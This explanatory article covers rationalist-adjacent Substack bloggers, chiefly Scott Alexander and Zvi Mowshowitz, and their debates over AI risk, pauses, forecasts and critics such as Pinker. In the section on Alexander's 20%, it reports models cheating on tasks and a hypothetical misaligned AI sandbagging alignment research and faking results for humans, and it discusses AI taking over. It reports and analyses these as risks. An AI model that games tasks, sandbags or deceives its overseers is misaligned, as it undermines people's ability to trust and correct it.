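# The rationalist-adjacent Substack blogs and their arguments about AI progress and risk

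## How one blog's readers became a network of Substack writers

The rationalist-adjacent blogs belong to a loose network of writers, most of them now on the newsletter platform Substack, who argue about how fast artificial intelligence is advancing, how dangerous it is and how AI companies behave. The network grew out of the readership of Slate Star Codex (SSC), a blog that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote from 2013 to 2020 and then continued on Substack as Astral Codex Ten (ACX). The network's main writers on AI are Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase.

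The blogs grew out of the rationalist community, which has gathered around the forum LessWrong and related sites since the late 2000s. Its members try to reason with explicit probabilities and have long worried about AI. Sheon Han's *Rat Traps*, a critical history of the genre, traces it to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about cognitive biases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent contributor, started LessWrong in 2009, and his long series of essays, the Sequences, became the community's founding text. Within a few years, some of LessWrong's top writers, including Alexander and Katja Grace, had their own blogs. "Rationalist-adjacent" usually describes writers who read and answer these people and share many of their habits but don't necessarily belong to the community, though the boundary isn't clear.

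### From Slate Star Codex to Substack

Alexander had blogged before SSC under his full name, Scott Siskind, and this hurt his search for a job in psychiatry. In *Still Alive* (2021), he describes an interviewer who had found the blog through a web search and asked whether keeping one made him unprofessional. He got no training post that year. He deleted the blog, restarted under his first and middle names, and launched SSC in February 2013. It covered medicine, politics, philosophy and AI. According to *Rational Magic* in The New Atlantis, it attracted enthusiastic commenters as well as passive readers.

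In 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the New York Times, told Alexander that an article he was preparing about the blog would give Alexander's surname. Alexander, a psychiatrist, objected that his patients should not be able to look up his daily opinions, and said he feared for his safety. On 23 June he took down all 1,557 posts and left a protest in their place. About 513,000 people read the protest and 7,500 signed a petition. Mowshowitz, one of the bloggers who protested, posted the message he had sent. The archive came back in July with comments switched off.

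Alexander returned on 21 January 2021, on Substack and under his real name. He had left his job, and Substack had persuaded him that he could make decent money from writing. His first post there was fairly conciliatory. He attributed the dispute to a rule about names that some editors applied more rigidly than others, and apologised for giving the Times barely a day's warning and for causing a flood of email to one editor. He also believed that the paper had dropped the article.

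*Silicon Valley's Safe Space* (Metz, 2021), published on 13 February, presented Slate Star Codex as a window into the minds of technology leaders. Alexander answered four of its claims within a day or so in *Statement on New York Times Article*. Metz had written that Alexander "aligned himself with Charles Murray", who proposed a link between race and IQ. Alexander replied that he had agreed with Murray about a guaranteed income for poor people who cannot retrain, not about race and IQ. Metz had also reported that Alexander compared some feminists to Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Alexander said that he meant one group whom he accused of bullying, and that he had crossed the line out years before. In his other two replies, he denied being a bad ally to women in technology and said he barely knew the right-wing Silicon Valley figures at issue.

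The paragraph that Alexander reprints mostly supports what he says about Murray. It discusses class and a basic income, not race, though it does touch on heredity. He has less evidence for his account of the Times's motive. He called the article retaliation for his protest, based on warnings from people he does not name, but three weeks earlier he had written that he did not think anyone at the Times bore him ill will, at least at first. In *A grand anticlimax* (2021), the computer scientist and blogger Scott Aaronson read the article as calling rationalism a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He accepted the charge in the sense that people who learn to think for themselves will sometimes think bad things. *The Framers and the Framed*, an essay on the history and politics blog The Scholar's Stage, made the useful complaint that the disputants were conflating half a dozen questions. Whether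 the Times was right to print Alexander's name, for example, is separate from whether Metz described the blog fairly.

### Who writes, and what ties them together

On the day ACX opened, LessWrong's list of new posts also included a long update on Covid-19 by Mowshowitz. He later used the same format, a dated digest of news with his comments, to cover AI. His weekly AI series reached number 197 on 3 December 2026. He publishes about five posts a week, all free to read. He considers himself a journalist but is unusually lenient with sources, who may go off the record after they have spoken.

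Dynomight is a pseudonymous blogger, and the Roots of Progress Institute's *Dynomight* page gives no other name. The blog covers many subjects, including statistics, health, aspartame, air purifiers and AI. Its posts on AI include *Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments*, from 2025.

Some of the people these writers argue with most are not rationalists. Freddie deBoer, a self-described old-school Marxist who writes mainly about American politics, doubts the larger claims for AI and has backed his doubts with a wager. Tyler Cowen, an economist, runs the blog Marginal Revolution with Alex Tabarrok. In *Substack and Other Blog Recommendations*, Mowshowitz credits Cowen with invaluable help, through links and the grant programme Emergent Ventures, and says he has great fun sparring with him. He also says he has become increasingly frustrated with Cowen on AI and suspects him of slanting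 his rhetoric.

The oldest tie between the blogs is the blogroll, a list of other blogs that an author recommends. Substack has built this feature into its software. Mowshowitz reports that about half of his subscribers came through other blogs' recommendations, and that his own recommendations have produced roughly one subscription elsewhere for every two he has. He has turned down every offer to trade recommendations. Bloggers also write posts in reply to other posts, sometimes naming the other writer in the title, as in Alexander's "Contra Grant On Exaggerated Differences". ACX readers talk to one another in a weekly open thread, an unofficial subreddit and a Discord server, and at meetups in many countries.

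Since 2025 the network has also had a training program for writers called Inkhaven. Residents spend a month at Lighthaven, the rationalists' campus in Berkeley, and must publish a post every day or leave. The program's announcement, *The Inkhaven Residency*, cited the essays of Alexander, Yudkowsky and the investor Paul Graham as models and argued that many talented people were not practicing enough. The first cohort met in November 2025 and had 41 writers, according to *5 things I learned after 10 days of Inkhaven*. In *Open Thread 418*, Alexander lists himself, Mowshowitz, Aaronson and the essayist Gwern among those who ran sessions, and gives residents' average rating as 8 out of 10. Alexander had agreed to advise the second cohort, in April 2026, but missed the first half of the month because of a trip.

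The third runs from 10 November to 11 December 2026. In *Inkhaven 3*, Vishal Prasad expected 40 residents and named 13 initial advisers. Alexander is first on the list, which also includes the economist Scott Sumner, the journalist Jesse Singal and the pseudonymous bloggers of Slime Mold Time Mold. Prasad says he is attached to the goal of "producing more Scott Alexanders", but he has also sought advisers from outside rationalist blogging, including a film critic, because he thinks rationalist bloggers pay too little attention to prose.

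### Habits of argument

Writers in the network give numerical probabilities for beliefs that most columnists would qualify only with words like "probably." The blogger who writes Bayesian Investor, which is on Alexander's list, was "around 50% confident" that the world would avoid an AI catastrophe if developers took ordinary care and built AI as a collection of separate services instead of a single agent.

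These writers also like to define their terms before arguing. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) first defines "superhuman" AI as systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. It then sets out the case for existential risk, with the reasons people give for it, before turning to the gaps Grace sees in it.

The bloggers make corrections publicly. A reader challenged Dynomight's statement that carbon dioxide is known to impair thinking. Dynomight went through the studies and was persuaded by a Navy experiment that the large effects reported earlier were not real. Dynomight then changed the post's wording to "sometimes claimed to be" and rated the original claim "90% wrong". Alexander gives objectors a post of their own. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a sequel to a post about the economist Daron Acemoglu, he reprinted a reader's argument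 that narrow AI will never lead to superintelligence because algorithms do not become self-aware. Part of his answer was that he had no idea what self-awareness is and hated having the discussion.

Writers in the network also send readers to people they think are wrong. Mowshowitz recommends Robin Hanson, the economist who now writes Overcoming Bias alone, although the two disagree about every aspect of AI, including whether people should welcome their own extinction by it. Mowshowitz thinks Hanson will amplify almost anything that supports Hanson's side, but finds even this useful because it makes him look at the opposing case.

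One example of each habit shows that it exists, but not how often writers follow it. Han thinks several of these habits have become mannerisms, such as filling posts with "noisy numbers" and opening with a note on the author's "epistemic status" (how sure the author is). Han thinks these notes worked when Alexander wrote them but grate when his imitators do.

### What the blogs wrote about AI risk in 2022

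Members of this network once wrote remarkably little about AI risk, given its origins. In June 2022 Grant Demaree asked on LessWrong why the people most exposed to the arguments of Yudkowsky's research institute had so little to say about them. He took Alexander's blogroll as the canonical list of rationalist-adjacent writers, searched each blog for its author's view of the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), and sorted the authors by position. He would have preferred to test whether they considered AGI the single most important risk over a period of 5 to 40 years, but almost none of them had stated their views in that much detail.

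| Position on AGI risk | Number | Writers or blogs |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees, with original analysis | 2 | Mowshowitz, Holden Karnofsky |
| Agrees | 4 | Jacob Falkovich, Kelsey Piper, Steve Hsu, Applied Divinity Studies |
| Ambivalent | 2 | Cowen, Julia Galef |
| No stated opinion, to Demaree's surprise | 3 | Good Optics, Rohit Krishnan, Razib Khan |
| No stated opinion, subject off-topic | 5 | Zeynep Tufekci, Derek Lowe, Slime Mold Time Mold, deBoer, Greg Cochran |
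| Partly disagrees | 3 | Aaronson, Bayesian Investor, Dynomight |
| Disagrees | 2 | Nintil, The Scholar's Stage |

The groups add up to 21, although Demaree writes of 20 blogs. Some placements rest on very little evidence. He put Dynomight among the partial dissenters because of a passage about inventing jobs for people in an automated economy, and said this was a guess. He put The Scholar's Stage in the last row because of a footnote that mocked donations to stop "Skynet".

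Karnofsky, who came to the subject from the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, had devoted 28 of the 88 posts on his blog Cold Takes to AI risk, nearly a third. By Demaree's count, that was more than ten times anyone else's rate; the others who mentioned AI risk did so in only one or two posts out of hundreds.

Demaree thought that at least five and perhaps nine of the writers were silent because they disagreed, and another five because they specialised in other subjects, such as pharmaceutical chemistry. Cowen and Galef had both said that AGI was unusually hard to think about. Five other writers agreed but still kept fairly quiet, which he suggested was due to a mixture of the topic's difficulty, lack of expertise, an unreceptive audience and fear of doing harm by arguing badly. He wanted all of them to write more, since he saw them as a main route for ideas to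 travel from LessWrong to mainstream opinion.

Two of the bloggers replied, and their answers only partly fit his list. Applied Divinity Studies took AI risk seriously but had nothing "particularly smart to say" about it, and had confirmed this by spending a few days on the subject every couple of years. Nintil's writer had counted as one of the two outright dissenters because he had endorsed an argument that intelligence brings diminishing returns in an unpredictable world. He now amended the post to say that even an AI no smarter than people would have the advantages of speed and of running many copies at once. He explained his silence by saying that he liked to read everything on a topic before writing, thought AGI was still some way off, and assumed that more motivated people were already dealing with it.

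Mowshowitz now describes his blog as primarily about AI, but in 2022 Demaree wrote that "even Zvi" spent very few posts on AI risk. The AI series seems to have begun about nine months later, around the beginning of March 2023, if we count back one week per issue from number 197. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has at least 20 headed sections and links to separate posts on a new OpenAI model and on OpenAI's outside evaluators.

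The two tallies measure slightly different things. Demaree counted posts about risk, while much of *AI #197* is about shopping agents, copyright and the job market. A digest that long also counts as one post, the same as a short note. Tallies don't show what writers believe if they rarely discuss the subject. Mowshowitz wrote in December 2017 that AGI would by default wipe out everything of value in the universe unless people did hard and careful work on safety, but he wrote mostly about other things for the next five years.

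## What the posts argue about AI danger, AI companies and a slowdown

Alexander set out his views on AI most fully in *My AI Opinions*, which he posted on Astral Codex Ten on 11 June 2026 because someone had misread them. The post mostly lists probabilities, with reasons each might be too high or too low. Many of them depend on what he calls the point of no return, the moment after which humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them.

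### Alexander's 20% and what it leaves out

Alexander thinks that if AI companies worked on safety only as much as ordinary commercial incentives reward, there would be a 50% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return would want to eliminate humanity. He argues that values like ours are a tiny fraction of those a mind could have, so training will probably produce different values, and an AI with other goals would want humans out of the way. Many current models already cheat on their tasks, which suggests to him that the trouble will start early.

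On the other side, today's language models seem friendly and don't seem to plot. They also appear to know what people value, so developers can use them to grade other models' behaviour during training. Alexander also cites research on "emergent misalignment", the finding that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave worse in many others. If good and evil are linked like this inside a model, training it to be good in a few respects may make it better in others too.

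He lowers the 50% to 20% when he accounts for the safety work that companies do now, mainly because he expects AI to do much of that work. An AI no smarter than the best human researchers might be able to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, because a company could run millions of copies for the equivalent of centuries. If this AI arrives before AIs that could overpower humanity, it can help make them safe.

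Alexander thinks this could fail in two ways. AI may become good at alignment late, because alignment is partly philosophical and companies mostly train AI on other kinds of tasks. A misaligned AI might also "sandbag", or deliberately do the research badly. He replies to the second worry that an AI with its own goals would want its successor to share them, so it would have to solve alignment for itself while giving humans faked results. He thinks humans could plausibly catch it doing both, for instance by promising another AI a place in the future if it hands over the real research.

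If the first AIs past the point of no return don't eliminate humanity, Alexander gives a further 30% chance that something else permanently limits human potential. Examples are a partly misaligned AI, an AI loyal to an abhorrent regime, or a nuclear war started by whoever was about to lose the race. He doubts a company could make itself dictator, because the chief executive would need the alignment and security staff to join the conspiracy. He finds a government coup scarier.

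The 30% applies only to the 80% of cases in which humanity survives the first danger, so the chance of either loss is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. Alexander's p(doom), his headline probability of an AI catastrophe, includes only the 20%. Many people would also count a permanent dictatorship as doom, so comparing his 20% with another writer's broader figure makes him seem more optimistic than he is.

Alexander's 20% p(doom) is also a rough estimate. He puts the chance of an international pause at 40% and calculates that this should lower his p(doom) to perhaps 12%. He keeps it at 20% because pauses are more likely in worlds that were already going well and because a pause mostly postpones the danger. His estimate is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it with the possibility of one, and he rounds both to 20%. He concedes that he may be attached to a number that sounds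 neither too high nor too low. He also suspects that he is more optimistic than most alignment researchers because he doesn't understand their techniques well enough to see the flaws.

Dynomight thinks the case for worry can be much simpler. *Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments* (2025) describes a hypothetical spaceship bringing a small crew of aliens to Earth, weak and unarmed but each with an IQ of 300. Most people would find this concerning without any theory of how the aliens might attack, and Dynomight thinks AI of the same ability should concern them too. This argument has fewer premises than Alexander's but establishes less. It gives no way to choose between a 2% risk and a 50% one, and someone who doubts that AI will become that intelligent can accept it and remain unworried.

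Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than Alexander and less definite. In *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that AIs able to do all remote work, or even to overthrow governments, might or might not arrive within a year if nobody slows down. A week later, in *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he gave thanks that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed". He respects the view that alignment is close to hopeless while companies race, though it hasn't fully convinced him. He also thinks that building superintelligence could end in disaster even if somebody solves alignment, a possibility that Alexander includes in his further 30%.

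### The exchange with Steven Pinker

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects this way of reasoning. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprints his complaint that people who fear AI start from a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another". The blogger who posted it found Pinker harsh but held a similar view. Every extra step that must hold does make the conclusion less likely, but four steps with a 70% chance each still give it about a 24% chance, so a critic has to say which steps are improbable, not just that there are many.

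The direct exchange began on 20 September 2026, when Alexander, frustrated by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him on X to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). He called formal debates a spectator sport and thought people should bet on verifiable predictions rather than on who sways an audience. He apologised for any offence but still considered most doom scenarios preposterous, including one in which an AI uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips.

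Pinker's main objection was that these scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to dull humans to clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. This would also undermine Dynomight's argument about aliens with an IQ of 300, since that number means little if intelligence has no single scale.

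In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that later models will eventually pass humans. He said his argument needed nothing more philosophical. He cited studies that find a general factor of ability in rats and across animal species, and pointed out that the AI models best at translation are also best at sonnets and forecasting. Reviewing Pinker's record, he noted that in 2022, when GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing in the same way, but GPT-4 had no trouble with such sums.

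Pinker replied on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard in the novelist's voice, he held to his view that intelligence is a mechanism and not an elixir. Alexander seems to have the stronger argument about whether AI will keep improving, a question on which Pinker has guessed wrong before. Pinker's point about observation and experiment still holds, though, and Alexander had already granted part of it in June, when he wrote that new technology takes tinkering, so that if each advance needs more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence can fit a century of progress into one year. That is a reason to expect superhuman technology later, and perhaps a more gradual loss of control, but not to think humans will stay in charge.

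Pinker also objects to Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction by AI, which range from one in five to one in three. He notes that this makes extinction likelier than Marco Rubio's winning the 2028 Republican nomination. According to Robbins, Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", and Alexander defends calculating them. The Rubio comparison makes the estimate seem strange but doesn't show that it is wrong. Pinker is also careless about timing. He writes that Alexander has given no dates, so Pinker uses the year in the title of AI 2027, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. But the post that Pinker links to for the one-in-five figure includes Alexander's most likely scenario, which puts the point of no return around the late 2030s or early 2040s.

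Another objection is that AI depends on people to make its chips and generate its electricity. In Robbins's summary, Pinker regards this dependence as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander believes that people will hand over the power themselves. Alexander's definition of an AI that "wants to eliminate humanity" already allows for the dependence, because such an AI must have a plan for running power stations and data centres after humans are gone. So the two mostly disagree about how readily people will give up control, which has little to do with the nature of intelligence. They are further apart on whether AI can suffer. Pinker calls concern about it "depraved", and Alexander compares the sceptics to surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic.

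### Whether the warnings are a corporate plot

Some critics doubt warnings about AI danger because AI companies issue them too. They suspect the companies of hyping their products, distracting the public from present harms such as plagiarism, or seeking rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Alexander considers all these theories clearly false and gives three arguments against them in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026).

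He first argues that experts outside the AI companies are just as worried as those inside. His main evidence is a 2024 survey, led by Katja Grace, of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

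This is good evidence that the worry didn't start in company marketing departments. It doesn't show that outsiders are "just as concerned", because Alexander gives no matching figure for company researchers. The question also covers severe disempowerment, so its 10% is closer in meaning to his 44% than to his 20%. Grace isn't neutral, since she belongs to the network and wants AI development to stop soon, but the answers are still the researchers' own.

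Alexander also cites individual cases. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning with Yann LeCun, both began warning the public in 2023. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, isn't worried, which is the reverse of what the plot theory predicts. Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but he has just said that Hinton quit Google to speak out. The people who gave up money are more persuasive. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause, and Jacob Coxon probably lost millions by leaving Anthropic in September 2026. These cases show that some insiders are sincere, but not what the typical employee thinks, since the most worried employees are the most likely to resign.

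Alexander next argues that company leaders were worried about AI danger before they had companies. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, took part in a long discussion of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped rival developers could be made to cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to avert an arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

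This refutes the idea that Amodei invented the danger to sell a product, but not the milder suspicion that a company with sincere leaders might still favour safety rules that suit it. The story about Brockman slightly supports the cynics, because Alexander says Brockman's commercial faction usually beat Amodei's.

Finally, Alexander argues that plots like these would be incredibly dumb. This is his weakest argument, since companies sometimes do dumb things, and a few executives might expect to gain from talk of danger even if most would not.

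Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own interests are promoting the claim that AI safety is a "psyop". Johnston concedes that well-funded groups also spread warnings about AI. The evidence is useful for judging the campaign, but if it is a mistake to dismiss a warning because of who pays for it, the same applies to the backlash.

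Mowshowitz, by contrast, reviews what the companies publish as it comes out and checks it against other evidence. When OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026, he planned a separate post on the system card, the document in which a company reports a model's abilities, tests and risks. He waited another week to judge the models' abilities so that people could try them first. This kept the company's account separate from users' experience. Meanwhile, he reported that early feedback was unpromising, but added that the models were doubtless good. He can also be dismissive. In *AI #195*, he wrote only "All good" about that week's official assurances that various computer failures were not cyberattacks.

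### A pause, and whether to stop alone

Alexander would like the United States and China to agree on a pause. He thinks that if the US wanted one today and opened talks, there is a 15% chance the talks would produce a well-designed pause that satisfied both governments and most of the AI safety community. China might agree because it is behind in the race and would gain time, and because its leaders have voiced concern about AI. But experts in Washington describe China as a bad negotiating partner, and Alexander expects the Trump administration to mishandle the talks.

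He puts the chance of such an agreement before the point of no return at 40%. This estimate is higher, even though it no longer assumes that the US is willing, because there would be time for an AI disaster to frighten both governments or for a new administration to take over.

He has in mind something closer to a slowdown, in which each country would monitor the other's data centres and training would continue slowly enough for researchers to test every generation of AI thoroughly. He thinks this could gain 20 to 50 years. He guesses that a 30-year pause would carry a 5% risk of self-destruction by bioweapons, 5% by nuclear weapons and 5% by social decline, or about 14% combined if the risks are independent. He still favours a pause, partly because it might be much shorter.

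He nervously supports the activists who campaign for a pause. He worries that they create an us-against-them dynamic, might force through a badly designed pause, and spend their energy attacking alignment researchers and the most careful companies. Still, in June he thought more activism would do more good than harm, as long as it didn't come from a few people he distrusts.

These reservations grew into a public dispute in November over Alexander's post *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes him describing it as the idea that the only ethical course is to stop building AI and warn people, with no plan for what happens if others race on. Under SURA, a company that takes the danger seriously would have to stop building AI regardless of what its competitors did. Its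 worried employees would have to quit, even if they worked on alignment and thought their employer better than its rivals. A worried country would have to ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China carried on.

Alexander sorts the alternatives into Plan A, working for a global pause, and Plan C, which covers the futures without one. He prefers Plan A but expects it to fail, so he wants the leading companies to have careful people, whom SURA would remove.

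In June he estimated that a really good alignment team with plenty of computing power and time would lower p(doom) by 20 percentage points, compared with a team that its company treats as an afterthought. If there is a 60% chance of no pause, losing every good team would add about 0.6 × 20 = 12 points to the overall risk. That is a worst case, in which the resignations ruin all the teams and do nothing to make a pause more likely.

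Mowshowitz doubts that reasonable versions of SURA would do anything like this. He agrees that a large share of the good outcomes may come through Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects people who quit and raise the alarm to help bring about a pause. He thinks a moderate amount of quitting and raising the alarm probably helps Plan C as well, though he admits it is unclear whether the effect is positive or negative. He also thinks it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone unless one has a very good reason. Both men support a global pause, and Mowshowitz says their practical differences are smaller than they first appear.

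The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause that one company begins alone and ends if the others don't follow. In the meantime, the company would move its staff to alignment and product work. It would keep its alignment team, so Alexander's main objection barely applies, though the company might still lose part of its lead.

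In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) sides with Alexander for this reason. Safety measures take time and money, which a company can spare only while it is ahead. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker promises that this didn't affect his views. By contrast, Grace, who ran the researcher survey, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) that regulating AI too much would do almost no harm compared with regulating it too little. She compares those who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case he can never get warm again.

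The sharpest moral objection to Plan C came from Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who has counted Alexander among his heroes since he was a teenager. *Contra Scott on SURA* describes Plan C as a race in which the careful companies widen their lead, pause together just before superintelligence, make one AI as safe as they can and release it just before the others catch up. Buterin finds this functionally the same as the nationalist case for racing, since both sides tell themselves that they are the good guys. He also argues that racing fails an old principle of Alexander's, that people should prefer weapons that work better for the good side than for the bad, because anybody can race.

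Alexander replied that a pause by all governments is his first choice and a pause among the careful companies his second. If both fail, he sees no reason for the better side to surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert their army because war is evil, or one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes this reply and answers with other comparisons. In one, a militia plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards.

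Ukraine's army doesn't endanger Ukraine by existing, but the careful company's AI might kill everyone if its alignment work fails. Pace's militia is a closer analogy in this respect. However, his story has a government that can arrest both groups, and Alexander's worry is that no such government will step in.

### How far argument can go

In *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), the economist Tim Harford suggests that people make up a number because the question has too many parts to hold in mind. Alexander's preference for a round 20% partly supports this. But Alexander also sets out the parts one at a time and invites readers to fill in their own figures. Readers can then see that his 20% leaves out more than half of the loss he expects, or reject one of his estimates and see what changes.

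There are no past cases of AIs crossing the point of no return, so nobody can count how many turned on their makers. Alexander therefore can't show that a reader who estimates 5% where he estimates 20% is wrong. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that each of the main claims about superintelligence combines a direction with a speed and a scale. AI's steady gains since GPT-3 are good evidence about direction. Most of these writers' disagreements, including the one over whether a careful company should stop, depend on the speed.

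## How the forecasts, bets and home-made tests have fared

Alexander's forecasts of AI progress have dates, so readers can start checking them within a few years. They appear in the same June 2026 Astral Codex Ten post as his risk estimates. He uses "AGI" to mean AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and "diffusion gap" to mean the time between the arrival of that AI and the day AI actually does half of those jobs.

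| Forecast | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| Diffusion gap | under 3 years | under 10 years | no figure |
| From AGI to AI smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |
| From AGI to AI that could fit a century of technology into one year | under 2 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |
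| From AGI to the point of no return | under 3 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

All of this assumes no international pause and no catastrophe such as a nuclear war. In Alexander's most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 and more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s. He estimates that AGI will take ten years to spread through workplaces. The personal computer took about 20 years to spread through the workplaces that needed it, but there are signs that AI is spreading faster, and AGI could do much of the work of installing itself. The main reason he gives for a longer gap is regulation. He expects AI to surpass human geniuses four years after AGI arrives, before ordinary offices have finished adopting AGI.

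One reader took the 25% for 2027 as a prediction that knowledge-work employment would collapse by the end of that year, and offered to bet against it at three to one. Other commenters pointed out that Alexander had separated what AI can do from what it does. AI could be doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2030 if AGI arrived by 2027 and spread in under three years. If those two events are independent, the chance of both is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. The total probability for 2030 is somewhat higher, because AGI could also arrive in 2028 and spread in two years. Independence is also doubtful, because if AI improves quickly, it will probably spread quickly.

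Most of the evidence Alexander cites for his dates comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If horizons kept doubling at that rate, they would reach a month of full-time work in autumn 2027 and a year in autumn 2028.

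This fits the early end of Alexander's schedule, at least for software. The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts the date of any milestone by only about four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Models therefore got from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Today's horizons are well above the 2-to-30-minute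 range, so this is a better reason to distrust the early part of the curve than the recent part.

Whether the trend carries over to work that can't be marked automatically is less clear. Alexander wrote that abilities such as situational awareness "subjectively" seemed to be improving about as fast. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newest models' evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Most knowledge work involves some judgment of this kind, so METR's results support Alexander's 25% for 2027 less than the 27-hour figure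 alone would suggest.

### Why Bio Anchors came out twenty years late

The best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s was too cautious. In her 2020 Biological Anchors report, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, put AGI around the 2050s. By the time Alexander reviewed the report in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

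Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI. Nobody knew, so she used several biological comparisons, or anchors, such as the computing power of a human brain or of all the animal brains in evolutionary history, and took a weighted average. Then she estimated how fast effective compute was growing, which is the computation available for training multiplied by gains in how efficiently developers use it. She forecast that AGI would arrive when effective compute reached the amount required.

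Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Later data from the research group Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7-fold. Suppose AGI needed a trillion times more effective compute than was available in 2020. Reaching that level would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth, until 2042, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold, until 2032. Cotra's actual forecast was later than 2042, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly in later decades.

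Roughly three-quarters of the shortfall, on a logarithmic scale, came from Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The real figure was about 200%. By Epoch's figures, computing power alone grew 3.6-fold a year, the rate Cotra had expected from computing power and algorithms combined.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study that found the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for AGI because researchers could not work on it as directly as on a fixed benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious gains. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist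 noticed the weakness in her estimate early, but only in passing, while arguing that the model depended on Moore's Law.

Alexander defends the method more than the answer. Progress did come from computing power, and smoothly enough to measure. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch's numbers into a later version of the model, it gave 2030. Alexander thinks this shows that one bad estimate can ruin a forecast that gets nearly everything else right. He also doubts that the strange anchors skewed the result much, since the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and the most plausible one is near the average.

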